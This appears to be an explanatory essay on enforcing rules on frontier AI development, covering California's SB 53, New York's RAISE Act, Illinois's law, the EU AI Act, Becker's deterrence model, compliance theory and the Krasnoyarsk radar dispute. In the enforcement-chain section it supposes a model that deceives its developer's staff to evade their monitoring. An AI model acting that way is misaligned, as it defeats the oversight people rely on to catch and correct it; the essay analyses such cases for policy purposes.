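# Enforcing rules on AI development: why sanctions fail and whether combining enforcers helps

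## What it takes to enforce a rule on AI development

Rules on developing advanced AI now exist as company pledges, state and national laws, and proposed treaties. They cover how a developer must assess a model, what it must publish, and whom it must tell when something goes wrong. Following them takes time and money, and a company that skips a test or hides an accident may reach the market before a more careful rival. Enforcement is whatever stops companies from doing this. Lawyers, economists and arms-control negotiators have argued about enforcement for decades, but European and American authorities had no power to fine developers under rules written for the largest models until 2026.

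A norm is a rule that others expect AI developers or states to follow, whether it takes the form of a pledge, a law or a treaty obligation. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm, such as a fine, the loss of a market, a trade restriction or a prison sentence. An enforcer is anyone who can penalize a violator or block the violation outright, which includes customers and cloud providers as well as courts.

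A law can make a company's own promises enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to write a safety framework and comply with it. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a civil penalty. But the company drafts the framework itself, and a vaguely worded one is hard to break. The company may also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

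Most of these laws apply only above a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used the same threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The threshold also appears in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

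Compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders may be able to check it. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider both points when it reviews the statute's definitions each year. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and the legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks later and may need further legislation.

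SB 53 adds a revenue test. Its penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report serious incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

### The enforcement chain

To penalize a violation, someone has to detect it, prove it, decide to act, and then collect the fine or carry out another sanction. Suppose a large developer in California discovers that one of its models has deceived its staff to evade their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 classes this as a critical safety incident and requires the developer to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the developer does not.

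**Detection** fails when nobody outside the company learns of a violation. The Office runs a reporting channel for developers and the public, but SB 53 gives it no inspectors. Verification would fill that gap by using inspectors, instruments or records to check that a party is doing what it declared.

**Proof** fails when the evidence stays inside the company or the definition is open to dispute. The developer's lawyers could argue that the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it, which the statute excludes, or that the added risk was not "material". The definition also leaves out some serious events. The theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

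**The decision to act** fails when the authority lacks staff, has other priorities or gives way to political pressure. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalty, so nobody else can bring the claim if that office declines. Information must also reach the office that decides whether to act. Under the bill text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers report incidents to both the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. New York's developers report to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which must consider forwarding the report to the Attorney General but need not do so.

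**Collection or execution** of a penalty fails when appeals take years or the violator is beyond the court's reach, as a foreign government usually is.

Enforcers can impose a penalty only if every step succeeds, so the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the probability that they impose it) can be far below the amount in the statute.

### Who can enforce

The laws passed so far rely mostly on regulators and courts for enforcement, though their powers are quite different. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine a company merely for refusing a request for information. An American state attorney general must win a civil action to obtain a penalty under the new frontier laws.

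Police and prosecutors have a smaller role because the penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws are all civil. They get involved only when the conduct is already a crime under general law, such as fraud or breaking into a computer system.

Private lawsuits let people harmed by a violation seek a remedy themselves, but legislators have not allowed such lawsuits for breaches of the new duties alone. The New York State Senate's amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no private right of action, so a citizen cannot sue a developer simply for breaking the law. Illinois's law has the same exclusion. Both laws leave existing legal rights intact, so someone injured in an accident could presumably still sue for negligence, but would have to prove what caused the harm.

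Customers can refuse to buy, or can write safety terms into their contracts. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, told New York businesses that most of them would fall outside the act but might be affected through the checks that companies run on their suppliers. Tam, in *United States*, advises firms to review their contracts with AI developers for emerging safety and reporting obligations. This is lawyers' advice, which is weak evidence of what customers actually do. Insurers could in principle apply similar pressure by raising premiums or declining to cover developers that take risks they dislike.

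Employees contribute to enforcement mainly by helping to detect violations. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If a worker shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it before passage. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, although the statute also leaves open remedies under other state laws. The lawsuit protects the worker's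 job, but it remains up to the Attorney General to punish the developer for what the worker reported.

Hardware suppliers could also help enforce rules, because training a frontier model takes large quantities of chips that someone has to sell or rent out. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether a customer renting enough compute to train a covered model intended to deploy one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 puts no such duty on suppliers.

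Other states can restrict trade, withhold chips or close their markets. The European rules already work partly this way, since they apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The most extreme option is armed force, such as destroying a data centre, which no current AI law or accord provides for.

### The rules in place by December 2026

The main Western rules aimed at developers of the most capable models differ most sharply in what a violation can cost.

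| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission's powers in force since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; penalties only for those with revenue above $500 million | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
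| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | New York Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for missing filings | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing filing | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Illinois Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027; outside audits from 2028 |
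| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, voluntarily | Each company, with an auditor of its choosing | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

The European cap is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, it is €300 million. The American caps are fixed sums, and earlier versions of the bills set them higher. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation, while the final text allows $1 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment that finalized it on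 March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The total penalty possible under a fixed cap also depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 does not specify whether a report that arrives a month late is one violation or thirty.

The increase in penalties from $1 million to $3 million in New York and Illinois is a modest form of graduated sanctions, which start mild and rise with repeated or more serious violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the Illinois figures remained in the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

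None of the three state laws caps a model's capabilities. They penalize developers for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failing to follow their frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That seems reasonable, but a developer that publishes everything on time, follows a permissive framework and releases a dangerous model may have violated none of these laws.

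Illinois goes furthest toward requiring outside checks on AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to mandate independent third-party safety audits. The bill bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that hides an incident.

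The White House accord also calls for an external auditor, as the third of four layers of control. The first two are a company's own safeguards and an internal team that checks them, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports, according to the passages quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and its signatories accepted no penalty for ignoring it. President Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing" after the meeting, as ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord might still acquire some legal force through California's SB 53, which bans materially false statements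 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A signatory that falsely claimed to have all four layers in place could breach that law.

The state laws are not secure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. But an executive order of December 2025 directed the US Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A revision that one sponsor outlined in November would let more protective state laws stand. If Congress displaced the states without creating its own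 enforcer, that would be a shared failure, in which one cause disables several enforcers at once.

### Five views of the problem

People who want rules on AI development disagree about how to get developers to follow them. Some think developers break rules when they benefit from doing so, and therefore favor larger or more certain penalties. Others think many violations come from unclear rules and a lack of means to follow them, so helping developers comply is more useful than punishing them. Advocates of layered enforcement want several enforcers or types of sanction behind the same rule, so that one can act where another fails. A fourth group would rather control the chips that training requires, which would make violations difficult to commit. They doubt that sanctions can restrain a company or state that expects to gain enough from advanced AI, and they warn against building rules that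 depend on sanctions.

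## The case for stronger penalties

People who favor stronger penalties assume that developers break rules when they expect to profit. If so, developers will ignore any rule whose expected penalty is too small, however carefully a legislature drafts it. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968). He asked how much a society should spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of convicting an offender, and what size and form punishments should take.

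### Becker's model

Let g be a company's gain from breaking a rule, compared with following it. For an AI developer, this might be the cost of a skipped safety test plus the revenue from launching earlier. Let F be the penalty and p the probability that the company ends up paying it. The expected penalty is p × F, and a company that cares only about its average profit complies when

p × F ≥ g, or equivalently F ≥ g/p.

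A penalty equal to the gain would be enough to deter violations if violators always paid it. If only one in ten paid, the penalty would have to be ten times the gain.

Becker did not think a society should try to prevent every violation. Crime does harm, but fighting it takes resources, so there is an optimal amount of crime at which the total loss is smallest, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. Large fines also look attractive in the model because a legislature can double a fine by changing a number, whereas doubling the chance of conviction takes more investigators and lawyers.

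For AI rules, p is the product of the steps in the enforcement chain. Suppose that an authority has a 60% chance of detecting a violation, a 70% chance of proving one it has detected, a 50% chance of deciding to act on the proof, and a 90% chance of collecting the fine. These are invented numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones. They give

p = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.189,

so the penalty must be about 5.3 times the gain, even though no single step fails more than half the time.

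At that probability, California's maximum fine of $1 million deters only violations worth less than $189,000. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover comes to $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in turnover, enough to deter violations worth up to about $227 million. That developer takes in roughly $110 million a day. If skipping a test let it launch a model two weeks early, and the model raised revenue by 1% over those two weeks, it would gain about $15 million. The EU's maximum fine would deter it from skipping the test, but a single Californian fine would not.

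This comparison slightly understates what breaking the rules could cost a developer in California, because a court might count several violations and the developer might also lose customers over the scandal. But those customers would have to be worth a lot to make up a difference this large.

An authority can also raise p instead of the fine. The weakest step has the most room for improvement. If the authority in the example always acted when it had proof, p would double to 0.378 and the required penalty would fall to about 2.6 times the gain. Perfect collection would raise p only to 0.21. New York seems to be working on the earlier steps. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

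Doubling the fine makes up for halving the probability of punishment only if a company is indifferent to risk. Becker noted that people with judicial experience tended to think the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity, and he showed that this would be true if offenders liked taking risks. Founders who stake everything on a new technology may well like taking risks. If so, spending on investigators would deter them more than the simplest version of the model implies.

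Larger fines can also discourage companies from reporting incidents, and the state laws rely on developers to report their own. If an incident would reveal a violation with penalty F, and hiding it carries an additional penalty H, then reporting costs F for certain, while hiding costs F + H with probability p. A company that counts only money will report when F ≤ p(F + H). With p at 0.189, H has to be at least 4.3 times F. A legislature that raises the fine for the underlying violation without raising the fine for concealment by even more gives companies more reason to hide incidents. New York and Illinois set the same $1 million maximum for both fines on a first violation.

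### Where fines run out

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so if its assets are worth W, the largest gain a fine can deter is p × W, whatever maximum the statute allows. With p at 0.189, no fine can deter a developer with $10 billion in assets from a violation worth more than $1.89 billion. A start-up that runs on borrowed money has even less to lose. Prison sentences avoid this limit because executives value their liberty even when their company is broke, but the American frontier AI laws impose only civil penalties.

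Fines also arrive late, since an appeal can take years, while the company enjoys its gain immediately. A company that discounts the future at 20% a year values a fine due in five years at about 40% of its face value. In the example, this raises the required penalty from 5.3 times the gain to about 13 times. A company that expects to go bankrupt next year unless it catches up with a rival may not care about the fine.

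The most serious limit is the size of the prize. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), one critic says the leading companies are on a "$10 trillion mission" to create superintelligence, meaning models that exceed human intelligence. If a developer believed that figure, a violation that raised its chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion on average. Deterring it would take a fine of about $529 billion. Even if the prize were a tenth as large, the fine would have to be about $53 billion, or 44 times the European maximum for the developer with $40 billion in turnover.

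A government might see the prize as military superiority over its rivals, which is harder to value in money. There is also no court above a government that can make it pay a penalty.

One response is to take away the gain as well, for example by ordering a company to withdraw a model that it released unlawfully. This helps less than it might seem. The company still keeps g with probability 1 − p, so the fine must satisfy

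F ≥ g(1 − p)/p,

which is 4.3 times the gain in the example instead of 5.3. It would be much more effective to stop the company before it gains anything. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) describes a power for the US Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders against a developer when a catastrophic risk is imminent. But the authority still has to discover the danger in time.

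### Competition and the cost of complying

Rivals can raise the gain from breaking a rule even for a company that would prefer to follow it. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

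The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. If its competitors carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful of them would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but it isn't obviously wrong. It also fits Becker's model, because Anthropic could have lost its market position by pausing, while dropping the pledge carried no penalty except criticism. Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy, so it didn't violate anything.

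A law that binds every developer could change the calculation by adding a penalty and by reducing g, because a company that expects its rivals to comply has less to lose by complying itself. This only works if the rivals are within the law's reach and believe the authority will act.

Whether a larger fine helps also depends on who writes the rule. California lets developers rewrite the safety frameworks it holds them to, so raising the fine might lead them to promise less. Larger penalties make more sense for duties the legislature defines, such as deadlines for reporting incidents.

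### The sulphur dioxide programme

The best evidence for this view comes from American power plants. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress capped the total amount that power plants could emit, eventually at about half the 1980 level. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued allowances to emit one ton each, which owners could buy and sell. The programme started with the dirtiest large plants in 1995 and covered most of the rest from 2000.

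Most plants had to measure their smokestack emissions continuously, and their owners sent the data to the EPA. After each year ended, the agency compared a plant's emissions with the allowances its owner held. An owner with too few allowances owed $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for every excess ton and forfeited allowances to cover the excess. The statute made the money due automatically, so no prosecutor had to decide whether the case was worth bringing and nobody had to prove how much harm the excess emissions had done.

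The EPA reported compliance rates at or near 100% year after year. Power plants' annual emissions fell from almost 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2005, though other regulations and cheaper low-sulphur coal contributed.

In Becker's terms, the programme had a probability of punishment (p) close to 1 and a penalty far above the gain from cheating. An allowance usually cost less than $250 in the early years, while the penalty had risen to around $2,500 a ton. A fine of that size would have deterred cheating even if the EPA had caught only one violator in ten. Because both the probability and the penalty were high, we can't tell from the programme's success which mattered more. But it does show that almost all companies will follow an expensive rule when violations are visible and the consequences are automatic.

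Trading helped as well. An owner who was about to exceed the limit could always buy more allowances, so complying was never ruinous.

This may only partly carry over to AI. A regulator could easily automate the fine for a missing report, since it only has to check whether the document arrived. It might also be able to automate fines based on the compute used in a training run, if it had reliable measurements from data centres. But no instrument measures whether a developer assessed its model's risks honestly. A power company also had little to gain from emitting an extra ton, whereas a developer may think that getting ahead of its rivals is worth almost any fine.

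### When a fine makes things worse

A well-known experiment suggests that a small fine can be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents who picked up their children late from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, forcing a teacher to stay after closing time. Six centres introduced a fine and four served as a control group.

For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini counted the late parents. For the next twelve weeks, the six centres fined parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, which was less than $3 at the time. Lateness at these centres rose to almost twice its original level and did not fall after the centres removed the fine. The control group showed no similar rise.

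The best-known explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant to parents. They had felt some obligation to the teacher, and now they were buying a service. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe this account as intuitively powerful in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that the fine gave parents information. The parents' original agreement with the centre did not specify what would happen to a parent who was often late, so they might have worried that the centre would eventually refuse to take their child. Once the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, they learned that the consequences were mild. They would still have known this after the centre removed the fine, which could explain why lateness stayed high.

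Supporters of strong penalties reply that the 10-shekel fine was too small. The centres charged about 1,400 shekels a month, and an hour of babysitting would have cost more than the fine. The experiment didn't test a fine of 200 shekels, which would probably have made most parents arrive on time. I think this is a good reply to anyone who cites the experiment against fines in general. But while Becker's model predicts that a small fine will deter few people, it can't explain why lateness increased when the centres introduced one. Something other than the expected penalty was keeping parents punctual, and the fine weakened it.

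The lesson for AI is uncertain, since the evidence comes from ten centres in one city, and a corporation may never have felt the obligation that the parents did. The information problem seems more likely to apply to AI. A developer that doesn't know how a government would respond to a hidden accident may fear a ban or a criminal investigation, and a statute with a maximum penalty of $1 million could reassure it.

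### Daily fines in New York and Congress

Legislators have started to propose fines that grow with each day of a violation. A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would keep the RAISE Act's present maximums, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, but charge them by the day. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The RAISE Act originally allowed up to $30 million for a repeat violation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

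Daily fines would matter most for continuing failures. The existing act gives developers 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Under the new bill, a developer that missed the deadline by 30 days could owe up to $30 million, even for a first violation. Daily fines also avoid disputes over whether a long delay counts as one violation or many. They are harder to apply to a single act, such as releasing a model without the required assessment, because someone has to decide when the violation ended.

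RAISE Act 2.0 would also make violations easier to detect and prove. It would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research done by AI systems, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, so it could apply to a well-funded company with little revenue. The bill is still a proposal, and the act it would strengthen is not yet in force.

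The Schatz–Warner bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, has three Senate sponsors, Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would establish a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with federal civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

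Warner had introduced a different bill with a daily fine, the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that a model remains available in violation of these requirements. The minimum prevents a court from reducing the fine to a token amount.

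The invented probability of 0.189 gives a rough sense of what the main proposals would deter. The table assumes one 30-day violation and a court that imposes the maximum penalty.

| Rule or proposal | Fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (counted as one violation) | $1 million | $189,000 |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $7.5 million | $1.4 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $30 million | $5.7 million |
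| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | $30 million | $5.7 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | $90 million | $17 million |
| EU AI Act, developer with $40 billion in turnover | $1.2 billion | $227 million |

Only the penalties in the last two rows would deter a developer from launching two weeks early to gain $15 million. A developer would have to continue a repeat violation for 400 days before its fines under RAISE Act 2.0 reached the European maximum. The proposed American fines are much larger than those in current law, but still small relative to the revenue of the companies they target.

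The Schatz–Warner bill has not come close to passing. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Republican Ted Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). In early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

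Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. Attention has also moved to other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) named three serious federal proposals in early December, not including the Schatz–Warner bill. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

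## The case for helping parties comply

Becker's model assumes that whoever breaks a rule has weighed the gain against the penalty and decided to break it. Many treaty lawyers doubt this. They think a government that misses an obligation has usually misread it, lacked the means to meet it, or needed more time, and a larger penalty fixes none of these problems. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had served in government, set out this view in *On Compliance* (1993) and extended it in the book *The New Sovereignty* (1995).

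### Why states break treaties they meant to keep

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties, though they doubt that anyone could prove it. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it isn't clear how a statistician should score that record. The opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is equally hard to test. Chayes and Chayes prefer their own assumption because it is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance.

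They also think it is plausible that governments usually comply. Governments have limited time for making decisions, so their officials follow an existing rule unless someone gives them a strong reason to reconsider it. The rule probably suits the governments anyway, since they spent years negotiating it and didn't have to agree to it. And officials, like other people, generally feel obliged to obey the law.

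One cause of breaches is ambiguous wording. When Nixon was president, the main trade agreement banned import quotas, so his administration got Japanese steelmakers to limit their own exports "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the agreement. Writing longer treaties doesn't necessarily help, because every extra detail suggests that whatever the drafters left out is allowed.

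Another cause of noncompliance is lack of capacity. A government can promise to cut sulphur dioxide, but power companies and drivers produce it, so the government needs regulations, inspectors and money to keep its promise. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of them, and most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so.

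The third cause is that industries take time to change, so compliance measured soon after a treaty starts will look worse than it is.

To address these causes, states should report what they are doing, settle disputes over wording, and give technical and financial help to those who need it. If a state still doesn't comply, the others should ask it to explain why and persuade it to improve. Chayes and Chayes think states seldom use military and economic sanctions because these are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They also think a treaty can survive some violations, much as police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit.

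### Shallow promises are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but disputed that this shows enforcement matters little. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She counts the wrong notes at concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. Similarly, states choose what they sign, and they may avoid promises they would be tempted to break.

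They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires almost no change will have excellent compliance without enforcement.

Deeper agreements are more tempting to break, as a small example shows. Suppose two rival developers each release one model a year and agree to test it for d weeks first. Without the agreement, neither would test. Each week of testing by one developer is worth $10 million to the other, because it reduces the risk of an accident that would discredit both. Testing for d weeks costs a developer d² million dollars, because it loses customers faster as the delay grows. If both comply, each gains 10d − d² million dollars a year. A developer that secretly skips its tests while its rival complies gains 10d million dollars, so cheating earns it an extra d² million dollars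 that year.

Suppose the rival always discovers the cheating a year later and responds by suspending its own tests. Both developers then lose the benefits of cooperation. The last column of the table shows how long the suspension must last to cancel the gain from cheating.

| Weeks of testing | Gain if both comply | Gain from cheating | Extra gain from cheating | Suspension needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
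| 1 | $9 million | $10 million | $1 million | 1.3 months |
| 3 | $21 million | $30 million | $9 million | 5.1 months |
| 5 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million | 12 months |

A five-week agreement is best for both developers, but it needs a punishment about nine times as long as a one-week agreement does. If they can't credibly threaten a punishment that long, they might settle for one week. They would then comply perfectly, but each would be $16 million a year worse off than under the five-week agreement.

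Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

Their historical evidence is mixed but mostly supports them. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, so complying with it required little. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their agreements required more of them. Either party to a dispute could once veto a panel's ruling, but under the World Trade Organization a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than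 announced, which is hard to explain by ambiguous wording.

Oil tankers are a more complicated case. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied despite the expense. Supporters of the managerial view, as Downs and colleagues call the Chayeses' approach, credit a rule that inspectors could easily check. But ports could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Inspection and punishment worked together, so the case doesn't show that either would have worked alone.

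Some cases are awkward for Downs and colleagues too. They admit that the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without any formal penalties, although they wonder whether a collapsing Soviet Union would have made those cuts anyway. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. And nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, which makes it easy to call any successful treaty shallow after the fact. I still think they are right in their main warning, that we can learn little from a high compliance rate until we know how much the rule required.

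### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Large radars take years to build and could guide such defences, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983, the United States accused the Soviet Union of building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory.

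The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In fact, the military wanted to close a gap in its early-warning system and chose the site to save money. A legal site in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure, as the arms control expert Michael Krepon explains in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

In an internal note from December 1986, the Soviet defence official Vitaly Katayev (1986) wrote that the Krasnoyarsk radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, so the violation was not an honest misreading. Chayes and Chayes themselves treat Krasnoyarsk as the one alleged Soviet violation of an arms treaty that wasn't open to reasonable dispute.

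Ambiguity did play a part, though, because the two sides had never agreed on how to tell a space-tracking radar from a missile-defence radar. The American diplomat Edward Ifft (1988), in a *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, blamed this for giving the Soviets their cover story. The Soviets had also built earlier radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and some analysts thought they were encouraged to go further because the United States had not protested.

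Persuasion alone achieved little at first. By August 1988, American officials had spent more than five years urging the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar, both in the treaty's commission for such disputes and through other diplomats. In November 1987, six senior Soviet officials suggested dismantling the equipment as a "last resort" if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years, according to a memo in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. Soviet negotiators made this offer publicly in 1988 and also proposed turning the site into an international space research centre.

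The United States refused to offer anything in return for the correction of a violation. In a 1988 directive quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Reagan administration decided not to sign any agreement on strategic arms or space weapons until the Soviet Union removed the radar. American negotiators repeated this condition at the treaty's review that August, in the *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), and threatened to declare a material breach, which could have justified suspending the treaty.

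In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev promised unconditionally to dismantle the radar. A month later, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly violated" the treaty. The Soviets had begun dismantling the radar by May 1990, and the two countries signed the strategic arms treaty, START, in July 1991.

Shevardnadze's speech suggests that the refusal to sign, rather than persuasion, led the Soviet Union to give up the radar. He said the radar had made Washington wary of further agreements and that removing it was "opening the way" to the strategic arms treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Soviet Union had also tried for two years to get something in return for the radar and then gave it up for nothing, which makes sense if it wanted the treaty more.

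But the refusal probably wouldn't have worked on a government that didn't want a treaty. Gorbachev needed cuts in strategic weapons and had come to power after the decision to build the radar. A Soviet diplomat told Ifft that the people responsible were dead and that any solution had to avoid humiliating Gorbachev. Shevardnadze suggested that the military had misled the leadership, which let him admit the violation without taking the blame. He may have said this only to protect himself and Gorbachev.

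Talking helped work out the details of compliance. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, the American officials Nitze and Timbie specified that the two antennas and the buildings that held them had to be removed, but they were willing to let the Soviets keep the power supply and other structures. They also considered a joint statement praising the ABM Treaty, which would have made it easier for Gorbachev to back down.

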